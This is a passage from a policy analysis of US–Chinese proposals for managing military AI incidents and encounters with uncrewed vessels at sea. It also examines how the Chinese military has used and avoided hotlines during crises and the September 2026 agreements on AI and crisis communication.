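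Members of both delegations published an exchange in November 2025. Sisson opens it in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* by dividing an AI-related military crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. She suggests that the two governments first agree on how to rank the possible causes, for instance by risk, by the number of foreseeable scenarios or by how soon the technology will be ready. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, replied with more concrete steps, including a mutual pledge that a human would have to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as air intercepts and the shadowing of ships. Neither of the two Chinese replies took up that pledge.

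Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, proposed several measures that could apply to encounters. The two sides could announce deployments in advance, report on operations afterwards and run joint crisis simulations, so that each better understands how the other's systems normally behave. He suggested preventive rules and joint exercises for cases such as contested maritime zones. He also wanted logs that separate ordinary software errors from failures nobody can explain, and technical checks in crisis channels to help tell a malfunction from an attack.

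Sun would match the degree of human control to the task. Sun would require a person to approve or at least supervise each step in nuclear command and in identifying targets for lethal attack, but some reconnaissance and logistics systems could gradually come to run without one if they are reliable and leave a record. An unarmed surveillance craft like the glider of 2016 would probably belong to the second group. This is consistent with China's official position, which leaves such craft out of its proposed weapons ban, but it doesn't help a captain who encounters one.

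Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, replied in more political terms. She sees the two countries in a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. She proposes that both say which areas are too sensitive for cooperation, stop adding to them, and work together on the rest, starting with safety principles and best practices. She also wants the two countries to keep official channels open during crises.

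The most detailed Chinese proposal came in June 2026, a month after Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. It appears in a CISS collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Qi Haotian of Peking University suggests that the two countries discuss codes of conduct and set up a channel for AI accidents with a deliberately narrow job. Its users would not try to settle the crisis or assign blame. They would establish whether a reported anomaly was real, how far it had spread and whether someone had faked it. Qi lists what they should be able to exchange quickly:

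- the time window and the sector affected
- how confident each side is about who or what caused the event
- signs of spoofing, meaning false signals that mislead a system
- the steps taken to contain the problem

This would suit ships, although Qi does not apply it to them. If a US drone boat turned towards a Chinese destroyer, American officers could report when the malfunction began, whether false navigation signals might be responsible and what they were doing to recover control, without having to admit fault. The channel would be useless if nobody answered, and a message passed between capitals might arrive too late to prevent a collision.

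In the same collection, Dong Ting of CISS proposes adding an arrangement for suspected AI-generated content to the existing crisis channels, so that the two governments have a few hours to consult before they respond politically. The arrangement could be used, for example, if a fabricated video showed a ramming at sea.

The dialogue has also produced glossaries. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* describes two parallel lists, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts. A single shared list would have been more of an achievement. The parallel lists let each side see what the other means by a word, but negotiators would still have to choose between the definitions.

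### Comment on uncrewed encounters

Direct Chinese comment on encounters with uncrewed craft is hard to find, though Chinese-language law journals may contain more. The clearest statement since Yan Yan's 2016 comments to Huang about an appendix to the naval code is in *Strengthening Sino-US Maritime Crisis Management* (2024), published by the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. In it, Wang Xue, a visiting researcher at the school, writes about what China should do. Wang thinks both countries' heavy use of unmanned platforms raises the risk of friction. Wang says they should consider norms of behaviour for such devices, particularly in the deep sea, and that specialists in naval science and technology could help draft them.

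Wang also wants the two militaries to agree on minimum distances between their ships and aircraft for different kinds of encounter. The present code sets no such distances. They would be especially useful for uncrewed craft, because a fixed number is much easier to write into software than a commander's judgement about another crew's training and intentions.

Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said in Beijing in mid-2026 that China and the United States should lead the rule-making on military AI and not wait for Europe (Yang 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). He was not speaking about encounters at sea.

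The legal status of uncrewed vessels is unsettled everywhere. RSIS's *The Unresolved Legal Status of Maritime Drones* (2024), a general commentary rather than a Chinese view, concludes that they do not meet the current legal requirements for ships, warships or weapons. One has to infer a Chinese view from related cases. Hu (2021), in *Why Are the China-US Military Rules of Encounters Inapplicable to Coast Guards?*, argues that the existing rules do not extend to coast guards. The head of the US Navy had said in 2019 that Washington would treat China's coast guard and maritime militia the same way as the Chinese navy. Someone who reads the rules as strictly as Hu might also want them explicitly amended, as Shugart proposes, before they are applied to drones. The analogy is loose, however, because a navy's drones, unlike a coast guard, are part of the navy.

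### Objections to the US proposals

Chinese scholars have written little about the US proposals, so most of their objections have to be inferred from their views on crewed encounters and on military AI in general.

The strongest objection is that safety rules license close-in reconnaissance, the Chinese term for US surveillance by ships and aircraft near China's coast. Wang comes closest to making it. Citing a Chinese monitoring group, Wang reports about 1,000 sorties by large US reconnaissance aircraft over the South China Sea in 2023. Around 100 of them came near the mainland or Hainan Island, mostly within 30 nautical miles of the line from which China measures its territorial sea. When Chinese forces go out to identify, monitor or expel these aircraft, Wang calls this an "intentional encounter" and says that the existing rules hardly apply to it. Wang does not say that the rules legitimise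 the surveillance, but that conclusion could easily be drawn. Rules for safe passage presuppose that both craft will be present, so by agreeing to them China would be helping to make an activity it opposes safer and more routine.

The United States replies that the surveillance is already lawful, so there is nothing to license. Senior US officials quoted by Bresnick say that China uses risky manoeuvres "to coerce a change in lawful U.S. operational activity". Each government assumes its own reading of the law of the sea is correct.

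The objection is legally weak, because a rule about how two ships pass does not decide whether either should be there. China also accepted the 2014 memorandum and its 2015 annex while continuing to oppose US surveillance. The practical argument is stronger, since if the danger of a collision discourages some surveillance flights, making them safer would weaken that deterrent. Uncrewed craft make this worse from China's point of view, because they already allow the United States to watch the coast without risking a crew, and a ban on salvage would stop the Chinese navy from picking them up as it did in 2016. Wang's minimum distances might soften the objection by keeping American drones away from Chinese ships, though they would also keep Chinese interceptors away from the drones.

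None of these scholars says that encounter rules favour the stronger side, but several describe a China that is catching up and resents being held back. Xiao writes that Beijing sees US technology controls as denying its right to progress. Wang sees the narrowing naval gap as itself an obstacle to crisis management, and cites a ranking that scores the US Navy at 323.9 and China's at 319.8. A state in that position has good reason to refuse a cap on its forces, but encounter rules don't cap forces, and with scores about 1 percent apart, neither navy would obviously gain more from them.

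A salvage ban would at first mostly protect American property, more because of geography than strength, since American drones are more likely to operate off China than Chinese drones are off California. In Breaking Defense, Shugart urged the United States to adopt the ban unilaterally, which would put the first obligations on the American side. This would not correct the imbalance in whose property the ban protects, because only Chinese consent would stop China from taking the drones. The imbalance should shrink as China sends more of its own uncrewed craft into waters that the US and Japanese navies patrol.

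Chinese scholars and Americans share a more general worry about undefined terms. Sun says that in many supposedly supervised systems the human only gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene. Kahl points out that an observer can rarely tell which drones contain AI software, and suggests that the two governments agree on how to classify failures and define dangerous actions. These problems are serious for Kahl's own pledge of human authorisation, because a Chinese captain could not see whether a person had really made the decision. They matter much less for Shugart's rules, which apply however a craft is steered, so negotiators would have to define "uncrewed vessel" but would not have to define "autonomous".

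Some Chinese scholars also distrust American intentions. In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, Ding and Jiang (2025) accuse Washington of extending AI from conventional to nuclear weapons to keep its military superiority. Hu, writing for Tsinghua CISS, is more even-handed. He argues that both countries have exaggerated each other's capabilities and intentions, but doubts they can correct the mistake while they are competing. Xiao concludes that rebuilding basic trust is "the only viable path forward" for confidence-building measures on AI.

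Trust does not always have to come before an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other when they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and countries that trusted each other would have less need of one. Kahl accordingly recommends "no-regrets" steps that would be worth taking even without verifiable limits on AI. Shugart's rules also require little trust, because compliance can be checked from the outside.

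Some Chinese scholars now draw on the same history, despite Beijing's old dislike of the Soviet comparison. Qi recommends learning from US–Soviet hotlines and arms control agreements, and Dong says the Moscow–Washington hotline gave leaders time to think, though it resolved no fundamental dispute. Scholars disagree on how fast to move. Qi wants military AI to become a core subject of security talks, on a par with nuclear weapons. Sun, writing in the same collection, advises the two governments to deepen the principles they have already agreed on before rushing into substantive military dialogue. This approach would delay rules for drones at sea for some time.

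## How the Chinese military has used and avoided hotlines and crisis talks

Qi's accident channel and Dong's few hours of consultation would both depend on a Chinese official answering the phone. In several crises with the United States, no one with authority answered for hours or days, and after some political disputes the PLA stayed away from regular talks for more than a year. The PLA has behaved differently with India and Vietnam.

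### Who is at the other end of the line

China and the United States agreed on a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. A hotline for incidents in space followed in 2015. In October 2020 the two militaries added a working group where officials meet to discuss crisis communications. China Brief's late 2024 study *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* sorts China's hotlines with all its partners by the rank of the people they connect.

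| Level | Partners | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Russia, Philippines | Slow approval, a 48-hour window for responding, and political posturing once a call becomes public |
| Defence ministries | United States, Japan, the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN | The Chinese minister does not command troops |
| Navies and coast guards | Vietnam, Philippines | A long chain of command, and calls that nobody answers |
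| Brigades and battalions | India | Commanders set them up during conflicts, without formal protocols |

Hotlines are missing at the level of the theatre command, which runs PLA operations in one region. China Brief calls a hotline at that level unprecedented, although it also reports that China agreed to connect its Southern Theater Command, which covers the South China Sea, with Vietnam's navy. The head of that command, General Wu Yanan, spoke with Admiral Paparo in September 2024, but the call did not establish a standing line.

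An American defence secretary who reaches the Chinese defence minister may accomplish little. Dong Jun, who held the post in 2024, did not sit on the Central Military Commission, and his job was largely military diplomacy. Arranging and holding a call takes four steps: one side gives notice, the other agrees to talk, they set a time, and then they talk. Chinese officials need approval along the way.

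### Four crises with the United States

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said the bombing was a mistake. President Bill Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin, who did not speak to him until 14 May. The hotline between the two leaders was a year old, and nothing suggests a technical fault. China also broke off military exchanges, and defence officials did not resume their regular talks until January 2000.

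On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the island with 24 people aboard. Chinese officials put off communicating with the Americans for over 12 hours, according to China Brief, and held the crew for 11 days. That September the two militaries held a special meeting about the collision under their 1998 maritime agreement. A longer freeze followed, partly because the Pentagon cut back contacts. The yearly defence talks resumed in December 2002.

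Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan at the start of August 2022. On 5 August China's foreign ministry publicly cancelled calls between US and Chinese theatre commanders, the two countries' defence policy talks and their maritime safety meetings. Officers use the maritime meetings to review dangerous encounters, and China cancelled them while it was holding live-fire exercises around Taiwan. Chinese officials also reportedly did not return several Pentagon calls that week. The two defence ministers still met in Cambodia in November.

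On 4 February 2023, a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed North America. Lloyd Austin, the US defense secretary, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart the same day. China's defence ministry refused, and later said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere. In June, China's new defence minister, Li Shangfu, who was under US sanctions, declined to meet Austin in Singapore.

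China and the United States restored military contacts in stages after Xi and Biden met in California in November 2023. Their top generals spoke by video that December, officials held the defence policy talks in January 2024, and the maritime meetings resumed in April. Theatre commanders did not speak until September 2024, 25 months after China cancelled their calls.

The recovery was fragile. In November 2024, days after Xi and Biden had met in Lima, China's defence minister turned down a meeting with Austin in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, described this as the first breakdown in military talks in a year. Chinese and American officers still held that year's less publicised maritime safety conference, which dealt with encounters at sea. In 2022 China had done the reverse, cancelling the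 maritime meetings while its defence minister still met Austin that November.

### When China does answer

At least six hotlines connect local Chinese and Indian commanders along the Line of Actual Control, the two countries' disputed border of about 2,100 miles. Battalion and brigade officers can call each other as soon as a minor quarrel starts. China Brief finds that these are the only Chinese hotlines that work for immediate crisis management, without the 48-hour window.

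Hotlines and regular meetings between local Chinese and Indian commanders have not prevented violence. Both were already in place in June 2020, when a brawl in the Galwan valley killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese. The two armies nevertheless opened another hotline, in Sikkim, in August 2021. Their border forces are stationed opposite each other all year, which gives both sides a practical reason to keep talking. That reason is weaker with US ships off Hainan, which are there only temporarily and whose presence Beijing opposes.

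China has handled maritime hotlines differently with different neighbours. It agreed to the naval hotline with Vietnam in 2024, when relations were good. In August 2023, when relations with the Philippines were bad, it did not answer calls on an existing line during a confrontation over supplies to a Philippine outpost.

Chinese generals have also taken American calls when Beijing feared an attack. In late October 2020, US intelligence suggested that China's leaders thought one might be coming. General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called General Li Zuocheng to reassure him, and called again on 8 January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. Li took both calls, which stayed private until a book described them later in 2021. In August 2022, by contrast, the foreign ministry published a list of what it was cancelling. Milley's calls suggest that China will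 use a direct, private channel when it is afraid, though the Americans initiated both.

China Brief infers a general rule from China's behaviour, that Beijing's leaders see no immediate threat of escalation when they do not respond and take the danger seriously when they do. The 2020 calls fit this rule, but it would be risky for a US commander to rely on it, because he or she would treat an unanswered call as reassurance.

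### Four explanations for the silence

Tong Zhao, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that Chinese leaders fear an effective hotline would give the other side a safety net and "could actually embolden perceived American military provocations", especially surveillance near China. This resembles the objection that conduct rules license surveillance. Hu Bo argues that when major powers manage crises, they always want to limit the adversary with little effort and keep their own forces free to act, as well as prevent incidents.

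If this explains China's reluctance, China should resist hotlines with the United States in calm periods as well as in crises, and care less about hotlines with countries that do not patrol its coast. Its dealings with India and Vietnam fit this pattern, as does the Hainan collision. The Belgrade embassy bombing does not, because it was unrelated to surveillance off China's coast. The theory also doesn't explain why China has repeatedly agreed to new channels with Washington since 1998. China might have accepted them for appearance's sake and kept them too slow to be a safety net. The 48-hour window makes them that slow, whether or not anyone intended it.

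Wang Xue, who also proposed the minimum distances between ships and aircraft, argues that China uses silence as a signal. In Wang's account, China refuses and delays calls "to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure", and doing so also helps to prevent accidental escalation. If so, China should go silent after an offence and resume contact when relations improve. This happened in 1999, 2022, 2023 and November 2024, and it explains why China treats Vietnam and the Philippines differently. China had also suspended military contacts over Taiwan arms sales in 2008 and 2010. The theory is a weaker explanation for the first hours after the Hainan collision, when officials in Beijing were presumably still finding out what had happened.

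The officers who could answer may have had no authority to say anything, which would help explain those hours. According to Zhao, PLA officials are reluctant to start discussions with Americans unless the political leadership has explicitly authorised them. An officer who speaks first and gets the facts wrong could be blamed. PLA units also split command between a commander and a political commissar, the party's representative, and China Brief suggests involving commissars in crisis management for this reason. If this explanation is right, delays should be short and should be worst after a surprise, whoever is calling. Answers should be quick only where superiors have delegated the job of answering, as they have on the Indian border. The explanation cannot account for why the foreign ministry would announce that talks are off, or why they would stay off for 17 months.

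China Brief treats non-response as deliberate rather than a result of incompetence. That explanation is too simple, because the same study describes a procedure that would delay even an official who wanted to respond. If silence can also come from officials waiting for instructions from above, observers can't tell from it how dangerous the leaders think the situation is.

Some observers think that China uses the channels as bargaining chips, suspending them so that it can trade their return for concessions. If so, contacts should resume as part of a larger deal, and China should get something in exchange. Contacts have resumed this way, since leaders at summits restored military talks in 2023 and promised a new memorandum in 2026. There is less evidence that China got something in exchange. Washington kept its sanctions on Li Shangfu, and that obstacle disappeared only when Beijing dismissed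 him in October 2023. Apart from such trades, bargaining and signalling predict much the same behaviour, so it is hard to tell from these cases which one explains China's actions.

The Chinese military probably breaks off contact for long periods to send a signal, and stays silent in the first hours of a crisis because its officers lack the authority to speak. A new hotline would do little about a decision to stop talking. It could shorten the initial silence, but only if the officer at the Chinese end may speak without asking Beijing.

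### Chinese advocates of more channels

Several Chinese specialists still want more hotlines. Hu Bo has called for one between theatre commands, although he thinks existing rules and agreements already guarantee communication between front-line units. Liu Mei, whose research has state funding, proposes a hotline between the two coast guards for the South China Sea, which would cover vessels that the naval encounter rules leave out. Zhang Tuosheng, a former PLA officer and one of China's best-known specialists in crisis management, has argued for better crisis mechanisms for two decades. In 2006 he co-edited a volume of US–Chinese case studies with the American scholar Michael Swaine and wrote its Chinese chapter on the Hainan collision.

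Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie of the PLA's National Defense University are more sceptical. They write that the original proposals for such agreements had more to do with self-image and international opinion, and that the measures cannot settle the deeper disputes between two countries. Their article is about nuclear relations, so it is weak evidence of what naval officers think. They also hold hotlines to a high standard, since the lines on the Indian border were not installed to settle the border dispute.

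### The September 2026 agreements

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers AI in its seventh point. The two sides agree to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. In a separate passage below the numbered list, the two militaries agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

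The White House announced the same incident channel, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November. The Chinese text keeps the term "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

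Different officials handle the AI dialogue and the memorandum. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two countries' teams discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations days before the summit. Treasury Secretary Bessent has since been the main American official speaking on the subject. It is unclear whether anyone from the PLA takes part in the AI dialogue.

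The militaries followed up on 2 and 3 November, when the crisis communications working group met in Washington. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy bureau director in the PLA's office for foreign cooperation, led the Chinese side. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Pentagon calls the meeting annual, but China's defence ministry counted it as the fourth, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). If the count starts in 2020, annual meetings would have made this the seventh.

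The memorandum was apparently still unsigned on 20 November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), published the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, reviews the year's military contacts but mentions no signing. It quotes a Chinese military commentator, Song Zhongping, on the value of establishing and improving hotlines. Церковный (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, reports that the South China Morning Post's anonymous sources blamed slow progress on disagreements inside the US administration and said the two sides had hoped to finish around the Shenzhen summit. The sources could be passing on one side's version, but if they are right, Chinese reluctance is not the main obstacle this time. Trump and Xi have another chance to conclude the memorandum in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the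 G20 summit in Miami.

Whether the November AI dialogue took place is also uncertain. Before the trip, Bessent described a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, the day before the regional leaders' meeting there began, the governments had still not announced a separate date. The report of Bessent's interview after the trip, which AsiaOne carried, mentions no separate session.

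None of these announcements mentions uncrewed ships, submarines or aircraft. Bessent described the alert channel as a way to report serious incidents involving a country's AI models. That could cover a drone whose software fails, but would not obviously cover one that an operator steers into a destroyer. According to EconoTimes, the governments have not specified who will staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. A memorandum on crisis communication could help with any military incident, including one involving uncrewed craft, but its terms are not public.

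The maritime safety meetings are a more natural place to discuss the subject. Officers held them in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. In Shanghai, they reviewed how the two sides had carried out the 2014 memorandum and agreed on topics for 2027, which Global Times does not list.

### Slow lines and uncrewed craft

China Brief warns that a collision between a Chinese fighter and a US reconnaissance plane could escalate quickly unless commanders can talk in real time. Its examples all involve crewed forces, and Chinese defence researchers expect escalation to be still harder to control with autonomous systems. Even the few hours that Dong wants for consultation would be too short for the existing procedure, which allows 48 hours just for a response.

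The first message about a malfunction may also be harder to interpret than a pilot's report of a collision. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an AI incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack. Sun's technical checks and Qi's list of facts to exchange are meant to prevent this confusion, but neither helps if the call is delayed by the need for approval.

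An unanswered call between capitals matters less at first when ships are crewed, because the two captains can still talk by radio, as CUES expects them to. An uncrewed boat may have no one to answer the radio. If the boat and a destroyer are ten nautical miles apart and closing at a combined 30 knots, the destroyer's captain has 20 minutes to find out whether the boat is malfunctioning. Only its operators ashore know. Unless the captain can reach them directly, the question has to go up one military's chain of command and down the other's. Chinese and Indian officers at the border can avoid that delay by calling each other directly, but the US and Chinese navies have no equivalent for uncrewed craft.
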